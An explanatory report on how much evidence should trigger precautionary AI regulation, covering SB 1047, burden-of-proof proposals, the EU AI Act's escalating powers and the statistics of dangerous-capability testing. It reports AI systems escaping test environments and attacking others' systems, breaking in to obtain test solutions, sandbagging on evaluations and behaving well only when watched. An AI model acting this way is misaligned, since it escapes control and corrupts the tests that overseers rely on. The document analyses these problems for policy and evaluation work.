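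The review is a useful warning against believing every story about overcautious regulators, but its conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" goes further than its method allows. By default, it doesn't count a case as a false alarm until there is strong evidence of safety. It found roughly 29 real risks, 29 unsettled cases and four false alarms, so false alarms make up about 6% of these 62 cases. If regulators had acted on all the unsettled cases, and all of them proved harmless, the share would be 53%.

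Strong evidence of safety is also hard to get. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. Once a regulator bans a substance, researchers may lose the money and the exposed population they would need to show that it is safe.

Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles by critics, not from a random sample of regulations. The critics presumably picked the examples that looked most embarrassing, which would make false alarms seem too common. But they could not pick products that companies quietly abandoned or never tried to develop, so the list may also miss many false alarms. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often false alarms occur. Comparing the list with missed dangers is even less reliable, because the editors of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* had chosen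 the missed dangers as examples of ignored warnings.

Hansen and Tickner also did the classifying themselves, and Tickner had earlier co-edited a book on putting the precautionary principle into practice. They relied on official reviews, which limited how far their own views could influence the results. But when expert bodies disagreed, they usually decided the case was not a false alarm, so they resolved much of the remaining doubt in favour of their conclusion.

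A real risk can also be too small to justify the regulator's response. Critics complain that regulators overregulate minor risks as well as imaginary ones, so counting the imaginary ones can't refute them. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to precaution to companies protecting their profits and to scientists who demand very strong evidence. That may explain some of the objections, but it doesn't show how many precautions were worth their cost.

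The case for precaution doesn't depend on false alarms being rare. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, the cheapest policy led to 38 false alarms for each missed danger. If regulators in a similar position had raised almost no false alarms, they would probably have been waiting too long to act.

### Whether AI rules should wait for evidence

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, writing that there was little scientific evidence of such harm from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect this and several similar appeals to evidence in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based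 AI Policy*, and argue that they set the wrong default.

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made one of those appeals in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that if policymakers want a "highly committal" policy, the risks behind it should meet a high evidentiary standard. This is compatible with the cost rule, because a false alarm does more harm when the policy is expensive or hard to reverse. But a standard based only on the policy's level of commitment leaves out the size of the danger.

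Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. He is right that marginal risk is the thing to measure. If a search engine already gives a would-be attacker the same help, holding back a model prevents little harm. But he also makes existing law the default until someone measures that risk, and the people best placed to do so may prefer that default.

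Casper and colleagues think the available evidence is biased towards finding no problem. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are much easier to study than others. Researchers can easily detect a model making openly hostile statements about a group of people, but models trained to avoid such statements still express subtler biases that are harder to detect. Technology companies also fund or conduct much of the research that regulators would rely on.

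Bayes' theorem shows how much this matters. Suppose a dangerous model has only a 10% chance of producing a public report of danger, because few people are looking, while a safe one has a 2% chance of producing a mistaken report. If no report appears, someone who started at a 30% probability of danger should lower it only to about 28%. Passing the good test would have lowered it to 5.1%. So the absence of published evidence of danger is weak evidence of safety unless someone has looked hard for it.

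A good record can mislead in the same way. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986. Nine successes alone are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28% risk of disaster on each flight would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing nine in a row.

They also compare appeals for more evidence about AI with those the tobacco and fossil fuel industries once made. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The appeals are strikingly similar, but people have also asked for more evidence about alarms that proved false, so a regulator can't tell from the wording alone which kind of case AI is. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* had seventeen authors, and the paper also reports that five of them had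 industry affiliations that the article did not list. The five should have disclosed these, but their argument still needs an answer.

Casper and colleagues think the evidence needed to regulate depends on the kind of rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding a launch. But they think it is a reason to go ahead with process regulation, which governs how developers work, for example by making them register large models, assess risks, allow testing by outside experts, or report serious incidents. They list fifteen such measures, none of which depends on any particular risk being real.

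The cost rule supports much of this. Even weak evidence of danger can justify a registration rule, because an unnecessary one only makes some companies fill in forms. Requiring records may also be the only way to get them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help someone suing them. A company that follows such advice will have less evidence to give a regulator, even if its engineers know about the danger.

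Some items on the list, however, such as independent risk assessments, take time and skilled people. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things, but that doesn't help a smaller company that has made no such promise. A regulator can exempt small developers by applying the rules only above a certain level of computing power or cost, although both are poor guides to how dangerous a model is.

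Others fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. Their answer is mostly convincing, but it assumes that policymakers will interpret the information correctly. Someone who sees a list of incidents without knowing how many harmless uses there were may easily overestimate the danger.

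The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of scholars for advice, and Bommasani was one of the two lead writers of their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report still recommends that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, but it accepts modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. It also recommends rules that would produce more evidence, including public disclosure, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

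To show that policymakers need not wait for harm, Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. The example is a little too easy, because physicists have a well-tested theory to predict the explosion, while Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the science of testing AI as immature. A better argument for not waiting is that the evidence can change quickly. Between their draft in March 2025 and the final version in June, they judged that evidence had grown on both AI-assisted weapons and loss of human control. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

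### Making developers prove safety

Even with rules that generate evidence, the company still has to decide whether to launch next week. Some people would use a rule-out trigger to make that decision. Wasil and colleagues, in *Affirmative safety* (2024), propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to show a regulator that they are keeping certain risks below set limits. They point out that makers of infant cribs and builders of nuclear reactors already have to provide evidence of safety.

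Their illustrative limits are one in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and one in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock that society has not prepared for. They do not say whether these limits apply to each model or each year. The choice of unit would make a large difference, as it does for the aviation limit, which is set per flight-hour.

A developer could offer evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training. Testing behaviour alone may not be enough, because a model could behave well only when it detects that someone is watching. So a regulator might give the developer two models that behave identically on the chosen inputs, one trained to follow instructions always and the other trained to follow them only when observed. The developer would have to tell them apart by examining their internal workings. Success would give some reason to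 trust the tools used to check a new model, though it would not prove that the new model was honest.

Critics reply that the proposal amounts to a ban, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe. Their objection has some statistical support. If every launch carried the same independent risk, a regulator would need about 300,000 launches without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk was below one in 100,000, and no one can collect such a record. Nuclear engineers can estimate very small risks by combining what they know about pumps, valves and other parts, but Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on the inner workings of AI models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen the case that a model is safe.

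This is a serious problem for a limit of one in 100,000 combined with a demand for near-certainty, but less so for the burden of proof itself. A regulator could make the developer present its case first but accept reasonable evidence, such as a thorough search for dangerous abilities that found none. It could also accept evidence about training in place of test results. That flexibility would help to avoid a situation where developers learn to pass one official test and everyone starts to treat a pass as proof of safety.

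People who want developers to bear the burden of proof often cite drug approval as a model. But the FDA's critics say its excessive caution has kept effective medicines from patients, and some supporters would rather copy aviation. Excessive caution in aviation mostly costs money, and few travellers complain about the expense. Which comparison fits depends on what people would lose by waiting. Delaying a model that helps doctors find treatments may lead to deaths, as delaying a drug can, while delaying a slightly better writing assistant probably does very little harm.

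A strict rule might also stop a careful developer while a careless one elsewhere goes ahead. The cost formula already allows for this by raising the threshold when a rival's model would do some of the harm anyway. The objection is therefore much stronger against a rule that covers only some developers than against one that covers everyone who could build a comparable model.

A regulator could avoid some of these difficulties by separating the duty to test from the duty to prove safety. Every developer would have to let independent testers examine its model, so a developer could no longer get a launch approved because the risks were unknown. A model that passed could go ahead. If the test flagged a model, the burden of showing it was safe would shift to the developer, much as evidence can shift the burden of production in court. The good test would delay one safe model in five, and the developer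 could try to clear its model by showing, for example, that the model had memorised the test questions. The poor test would delay twice as many safe models, so the regulator would do better to improve the test first.

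## Matching the response to the strength of the evidence

In most of the examples so far, the company chose between launching a model and holding it back. It could also launch with extra safeguards, limit the model to certain customers, or run more tests. Some of these responses require the company to give up more than others, so the same evidence can be strong enough to justify one and too weak to justify another.

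Suppose that adding safeguards to a harmless model does 1 unit of harm, perhaps because the company has to check the identity of anyone who asks about pathogens, while halting its launch does 5. A missed danger still does 10, and 5% of such models are dangerous. Compared with doing nothing, safeguards make sense when the probability of danger is above 9.1%, as before, and a halt when it is above 5/(5 + 10), or 33%. A flag from the good test raises the probability to 19%, which is high enough for safeguards but too low for a halt.

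If the safeguards worked as well as a halt, the company would never need to halt a launch, since it would lose less by using safeguards. If they prevent only half the harm, their threshold rises to 1/(1 + 5), or 17%, so a single flag still justifies them. By halting the launch instead of using safeguards, the company would lose 4 more units if the model is harmless and prevent 5 more units of harm if it is dangerous, so a halt is justified only at a probability of at least 4/9, or 44%. A second, independent flag would raise the probability to 52%, and the company should then halt the launch.

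But if the safeguards prevented 8 of the 10 units, moving to a halt would require 67%, and two flags would not be enough. A company that wants to launch therefore has a reason to exaggerate how well its safeguards work, so someone should test the safeguards as carefully as the model.

### Stops and arrests

The law on police stops also ties the response to the strength of the evidence. Citizendium's *Terry v. Ohio* describes how, in October 1963, the Cleveland detective Martin McFadden watched John Terry and Richard Chilton take turns walking past a jewellery shop window, about a dozen times in all, and then talk to a third man. McFadden suspected that they were planning a robbery, so he stopped all three and patted down their outer clothing. He reached inside Terry's and Chilton's clothes only after he had felt their guns, and he never reached inside the third man's.

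In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Terry's conviction for carrying a concealed weapon because a brief stop requires only reasonable suspicion. The trial court had said it would be "stretching the facts beyond reasonable comprehension" to find probable cause for an arrest before Detective McFadden patted Terry down. For a stop, an officer must be able to point to specific facts, not just a hunch, and he needs reason to think that someone is armed before patting him down. The pat-down was a smaller intrusion than an arrest, and it gave McFadden probable cause for an arrest once he felt the guns.

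The vote was eight to one, according to Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule*. Justice Douglas dissented, objecting that the police could now search people on weaker evidence than a judge would need to issue a warrant. Allowing small intrusions on weak evidence also encourages officers to make more of them, and many needless stops may together do more harm than one wrongful arrest.

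The thresholds may also be too close together. In the survey of trial judges, they averaged 42.1% for a stop and 49.7% for an arrest. If a stop and an arrest did equal good when the suspect was guilty, these averages would imply that wrongly arresting someone is only about 36% worse than wrongly stopping him. That is hard to believe when an innocent person spends a night in a cell. An arrest probably does more good than a stop when the suspect is guilty, which would partly explain why the thresholds are so close.

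### The steps in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also allows stronger responses at later steps. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers meant to escalate in sequence: demanding information, evaluating a model, and requesting measures from its developer. A panel of scientists can raise an alarm before any of these. The table gives the trigger for each step, using the Act's term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

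| Article | Trigger | What it permits | Reported use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | The panel "has reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" | An alert to the AI Office | None |
| 91 | No evidence of danger needed | A request for documents and information | Requests in August and November |
| 92 | Information is "insufficient", or the office wants "to investigate systemic risks" | An evaluation of the model | None |
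| 93(1)(b) | "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level" | A request for mitigation measures | None |
| 93(1)(c) | "Where necessary and appropriate" | A request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |

Under Article 90, an alert must be "duly reasoned" and describe the relevant facts, much as a police officer must be able to justify a stop. The panel can also send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the Act's conditions for being classed as a systemic risk. The European Commission has recruited 60 experts for the panel. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority. If only 25 of the 60 suspected a danger, the panel could not send an alert, although that many worried experts would seem to be a reason for suspicion. After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter.

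Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the information a developer has supplied is insufficient to show whether the developer is complying with the Act, so a developer can't avoid an evaluation by supplying very little. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert", but the words "in particular" mean that it need not wait for an alert. It can ask for access to the source code and have independent experts do the evaluation.

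The Commission needs stronger evidence before it can request mitigation measures under Article 93. An evaluation under Article 92 must have raised a concern that is both "serious" and "substantiated". "Substantiated" rules out mere suspicion, but "serious" is less clear. It could refer to how bad the harm would be, which is a risk threshold, or to how strong the evidence is, which is an evidentiary threshold.

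The harshest measures have no such condition. Article 93 lets the Commission request a restriction, withdrawal or recall "where necessary and appropriate", a phrase that also applies to the milder measures. Read literally, this would let the Commission request a recall on weaker evidence than it needs to request mitigation, the reverse of what the cost rule recommends. The word "necessary" probably closes most of this gap, since it is hard to show that a recall is necessary when nobody has substantiated the danger or considered a milder remedy.

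So far the AI Office has used only its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

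In November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information".

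An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges the EU to use its full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter's case for an evaluation seems strong, because the companies have disclosed the breaches and Article 92 doesn't require proof of danger. But evaluations need scarce experts, and Christoph thinks the AI Office has far too few staff for its task. The case for a recall is weaker because the breaches happened during testing, so they are better evidence of poor containment than of danger from the models customers use.

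### Proportionality

EU measures must also be proportionate. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that this means a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A measure is suitable if it consistently serves the purpose of the law behind it. Recalling released models might not be suitable if the aim were to prevent escapes during internal tests. A measure is necessary if nothing less restrictive would work equally well, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

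In the example where safeguards prevent half the harm, a halt counts as necessary because the safeguards are less effective. Whether the halt is also balanced depends on the evidence. At a 19% probability of danger, it is not balanced, because its expected burden of 4.0 exceeds its expected benefit of 1.9. The safeguards are balanced at that probability, with an expected burden of 0.81 and an expected benefit of 0.96.

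At a probability of 40%, the halt would also pass the proportionality test, because its benefit of 4.0 exceeds its burden of 3.0. The company would still do better with safeguards, because moving from safeguards to a halt is worthwhile only if the probability is at least 44%. Proportionality can therefore rule out badly excessive measures without identifying the best one. Mougán and colleagues add that regulators have some discretion when the assessment is complex and a court would be no better placed to make it.

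The same principle limits how much testing a regulator can demand. Mougán and colleagues point out that regulators have no established method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate. One way to start is to use decision theory to calculate what the evaluation is worth.

### When another test is worth running

A test is worth running only if some result would change the decision. For simplicity, suppose again that safeguards prevent all the harm. Without a test, the company should launch without safeguards, at an expected cost of 0.50 per model. Acting on the good test's results cuts this to 0.24, so the company should pay up to 0.26 for the test, about a quarter of the cost of putting safeguards on a harmless model. A perfect test would be worth 0.50.

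The poor test is worth nothing because even a flag leaves the probability of danger below 9.1%, so the company would launch without safeguards whatever the result.

The value of a test also depends on the response being considered. If a halt were the only alternative to an unrestricted launch, the good test would also be worth nothing, because a single flag puts the probability at 19% and a halt is justified only at 33%. But if two good tests had independent errors, halting only the models that both flagged would cut the expected cost from 0.50 to about 0.29. A company should therefore plan the tests together rather than drop the first as useless, and it can save money by running the second only on models that the first has flagged. If the second test reused the same questions, however, it might repeat the first one's mistakes.

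Testing is also a waste when the danger is very unlikely to begin with. If only 0.5% of a class of small models were dangerous, a flag from the good test would raise the probability to 2.2%, still too low to justify safeguards. This supports requiring evaluations only for the most advanced models, as the Act does. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend using the amount of computation used in training as a first filter, because developers can measure it easily before testing.

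### Waiting while the danger continues

These calculations assume that results arrive before anyone can be hurt. Suppose instead that the good test takes a month and that a newer model will replace this one after ten months. The company can either launch without safeguards and add them if the test flags the model, or launch with safeguards and remove them if the model passes.

The table gives the expected cost per model in two situations. In one, a dangerous model causes harm evenly over the ten months. In the other, half the harm comes in the first month, perhaps because software makers have not yet fixed the flaws the model can exploit. The cost of safeguards is spread evenly in both.

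| Policy | Harm spread evenly | Half the harm in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| Launch without safeguards and never test | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Launch without safeguards, add them if flagged | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Launch with safeguards, remove them if cleared | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The company can launch without safeguards during the test if the harm is spread evenly over time, but it should begin with them if much of the harm comes early, because the test result would then arrive too late to prevent most of the damage.

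Some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), can't be reversed. Once the weights are public, people can copy them and remove the safeguards, and a test the following month can't prevent the harm. Suppose withholding a safe model's weights for the full ten months causes a loss of 1. Publishing at once has an expected loss of 0.50. Waiting a month for the good test, and publishing only if the model passes, has an expected loss of 0.31 when the harm is spread evenly. The company should wait even though the probability of danger is only 5%, below the threshold for withholding the weights permanently. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value.

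Permanent harm makes M larger because the damage lasts, so a company that has counted that in M should not lower its threshold again for the same reason. Delay can also do permanent harm. A small developer may run out of money while it waits, and a patient may die before a useful medical model becomes available.

### Temporary measures and how they last

Safeguards put in place at the start and removed later are provisional measures. International trade law has a rule for such measures in Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on food safety and animal and plant health. Countries normally need sufficient scientific evidence for restrictions covered by the treaty. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets them act provisionally on the information available, but they must then seek the information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk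 and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

A country can therefore act on weaker evidence if it keeps investigating. Japan once required exporters to prove that their pest treatments worked on each variety of certain fruits, including apples. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body held that Article 5.7 did not protect this requirement, because Japan had neither sought the necessary information nor reviewed the requirement within a reasonable time.

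Even with such a duty, temporary measures can last for decades. In 2003 the EU made its ban on five growth hormones for cattle provisional while it sought more evidence, and twenty years later the ban was still in force. This doesn't prove the ban was wrong, but there are general reasons to expect temporary measures to outlive their purpose. An official who lifts a restriction may get the blame for any later harm, while few people notice what is lost by keeping it. Businesses that the restriction protects from competition will defend it. The restriction may also prevent people from collecting the evidence that would show it was unnecessary, as can happen when a substance is banned.

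An expiry date makes someone reconsider a safeguard, but letting it expire automatically can be a mistake if nobody has done the follow-up work. In the example, the flagged model still has a 19% chance of being dangerous, so its safeguards should stay until new evidence brings that chance below 9.1%. Instead of using automatic expiry, a company could assign someone to run the follow-up test by a set date and require a new decision then. AI developers that adopt safeguards provisionally need an arrangement like this. Article 93 lets the Commission make a developer's promised safeguards binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action, but it sets no date for reviewing those safeguards.

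### Choosing the response in advance

A company that chooses its response only after seeing a test result can adjust its cost estimates to justify the launch. After a flag from the good test, a manager who wants to avoid safeguards need only raise their estimated cost from 1 to 2.4, which lifts the threshold just above 19%. The manager may do this honestly, because disappointed customers next week are easier to imagine than an attack that may never happen. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds help prevent such motivated reasoning and help ensure that companies act on their risk estimates.

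But they also warn that a risk threshold may encourage artificially low estimates. If the company has fixed its threshold at 9.1%, the same manager can argue that a flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 instead of 4.5. That lowers the estimated probability of danger to 8.7%, so the model launches without safeguards. Fixing the threshold therefore works only if the company also decides beforehand how to grade the test and calculate the probability, preferably with someone outside the launch team in charge.

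A rule fixed in advance can also become outdated. A rival may release a similar model, so that holding back the company's own would prevent less harm, or engineers may invent a cheaper safeguard. Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, at least until risk estimates become more reliable. They also note that a company that fixes an acceptable level of risk can avoid committing to safety measures too early, since it can choose better ones later.

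But if a threshold only has to "inform" a decision, a manager could consider it and then ignore it. A reasonable compromise is to fix a default response for each test result and allow exceptions only for written reasons. The court in *Pfizer* required such reasons when an authority rejected its experts' advice. The reasons should rest on facts the company learned after it set the rule, such as a rival's release, and not on a new opinion about how much safeguards cost. Someone who gains nothing from the launch should decide whether to accept the reasons.

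Under the AI Act, the European Commission "may" use each of its powers once the conditions are met, but it does not have to. It calls informal discussions about compliance "a first tool of choice" and may turn to its formal powers if those discussions are not enough. This lets it avoid confronting a developer that is already fixing a problem. But Christoph argues that the Commission's first choices will affect how seriously developers take the rules. None of its early cases against large online platforms under another law, the Digital Services Act, led to a fine in the first year, but he says platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers. Developers who expect only more questions have less reason to spend money on containing their models.

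## What a capability test can show

Real dangerous-capability evaluations don't have known error rates like those of the good test, because nobody has a large collection of models already known to be dangerous or safe to try them on. A developer has to judge what a result means from how its staff ran the test.

Successes are usually easier to interpret than failures. A model that breaks into a practice computer system can do at least that, but one that fails might succeed with different instructions, different tools or more attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

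A success can also mislead if the model cheated. When OpenAI's models escaped from a cyber test in 2026, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI reported that the models did this to get the test's solutions. A score earned that way would be poor evidence that a model could solve the test problems, although the break-in itself was strong evidence of hacking ability.

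### How many failures are enough

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n failures and no success can ask how high p could be before such a run became surprising. By convention they call anything with a probability below 5% surprising, so they solve

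(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The answer is close to p = 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table gives the exact figures.

| Failures with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Excluding a success rate of 5% therefore takes 59 trials, and excluding 1% takes 299.

These bounds mean that a model with a true success rate that high would have succeeded at least once in 95% of such tests. They do not mean that there is a 95% chance the true rate is lower, because that probability also depends on the prior. A run of 59 failures is about 21 times as probable from a model that can't do the task as from one that succeeds 5% of the time. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that the model had the 5% rate should still think there is a 30% chance that it does.

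The success rate that testers need to rule out depends on how many times an attacker can try. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A hacker can often see immediately whether an attack has worked, and can easily try again. Someone trying to make a pathogen may spend weeks on each attempt without knowing whether it has worked. Ruling out success rates above 1% is therefore much more reassuring for pathogens than for hacking.

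In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a formal test. They start with the highest success rate a safety policy can tolerate and work out when the results justify concluding that the true rate is lower, even if the model has succeeded a few times. In a sequential version, testers check the evidence as it comes in and stop once it is strong enough under a rule fixed beforehand. When the capability is absent, this version takes up to 40% fewer trials on average.

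The paper also covers developers who test for many capabilities at once. With ten independent tests and a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model on each, the chance of wrongly clearing it on at least one can reach 40%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the number of failed attempts needed to exclude a 5% success rate from 59 to 104 for each capability.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative results had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. For instance, a test with 20 trials can't rule out a 5% success rate, even if the model fails every time.

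More trials help less if they are not independent. Suppose testers ask ten questions six times each, and a model that gets a question wrong once always gets it wrong. If they record 60 failures, they have learned little more than they would have from ten, so the upper bound on the model's success rate is nearer 26% than 5%.

The bound also covers only the kinds of task that the testers sampled. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) consider a model that will face several settings. If the settings have nothing in common, testers can't do much better than testing each one separately. They save effort only when the settings overlap enough for one sample of tasks to be informative about all of them.

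Claims about every possible input, such as "This model will never give usable instructions for making a pathogen", are even harder to support with tests, because a model could make all its errors on a few inputs that nobody tries. Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, testers who see only a system's outputs can't certify that it always follows a rule. Their proof concerns the worst case, and a typical model may be easier to certify. But a developer making such a claim needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the model works inside.

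### From a score to a risk

Even a tight bound applies only to the tasks in the test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually get from tasks to safety. Testers list the ways a model could cause harm, design tasks to stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If they can't, the developer assumes the model is safe to release. Each step can fail, starting with the list, because an attacker may think of something the testers did not.

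Testers need stand-in tasks because they can't test the dangerous task itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of biological weapons. Testers can't have an amateur build one with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. Failing the stand-in task is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the same ability, and a pass is alarming only if someone who can do the stand-in could probably do the dangerous task too.

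Written biology tests are doubtful evidence of danger. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

Testers may also fail at elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each and all of them with several attempts. A developer relying on the first result would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

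When the danger is misuse, testers only need to get more out of the model than attackers will. They have some advantages because they can remove its safeguards and train it further on dangerous tasks, but they lose these if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. When the danger is that a model might act harmfully on its own, testers would have to find the limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to tell when testers have reached it.

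The model may also behave differently in a test than in use. A model that can recognise a test might do worse on it than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Extra training can bring out a hidden ability if people can supply examples of good answers, but that won't work for abilities that people lack. Sandbagging was still an open problem in 2026. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the Google DeepMind argument under review gave no reason to rule it out. A model may also behave differently in use simply because customers have connected it to tools or a long-term memory that it lacked during testing.

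Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of escaping notice at each of four steps (the list of threats, the stand-in tasks, elicitation, and behaviour in the test), and that the steps fail independently. It then has about a 34% chance of passing, however many trials the testers run. If every safe model passes, a pass lowers a 30% probability of danger only to about 13%, still above the company's threshold of 9.1%. The company would then learn more from checking its assumptions than from adding trials.

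A pass also becomes less informative with time. Google DeepMind's paper notes that developers can't run evaluations constantly. They often look for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, hoping this will give them enough warning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that both kinds of ability could appear together, which would leave no warning.

Barnett and Thiergart recommend that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts, and that regulators stop development if the justifications are inadequate. This is a very strict rule-out trigger, because they thought that nobody could yet justify many of the assumptions. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the threat of a halt. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about new tests developed at Anthropic, Duvenaud likewise says it is really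 hard to support a claim that a model will not be dangerous under a wide variety of conditions.

Even if a model really has a dangerous ability, it may add little risk. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore want safety research to focus on harmful capability uplift, meaning how much more harm a person could do with a model than with conventional tools. Measuring this requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

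*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who used language models with novices who had only the internet, on biology problems that people could solve at a computer. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a more practised user might have got more out of them. But the tasks did not require anyone to handle cells or equipment.

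### A trial in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

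The core sequence consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models (5.2%) completed it, compared with five without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval includes both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling.

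The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some of the other results suggest that the models helped. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

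Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any improvement at 85.5%. These estimates call for some caution because the analysis was done after the main result proved uninformative, but other ways of combining the data gave broadly similar estimates.

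A company's conclusion should depend on how much help it considers dangerous and how sure it must be. The table uses two evidence thresholds, the 9.1% from the earlier example and "more likely than not", the standard in a civil trial. The first probability comes from Hong and colleagues, and the other two are rough calculations from their interval.

| Effect that counts as dangerous | Probability | Threshold of 9.1% | Threshold of 50% |
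|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement at a typical task | 86% | Act | Act |
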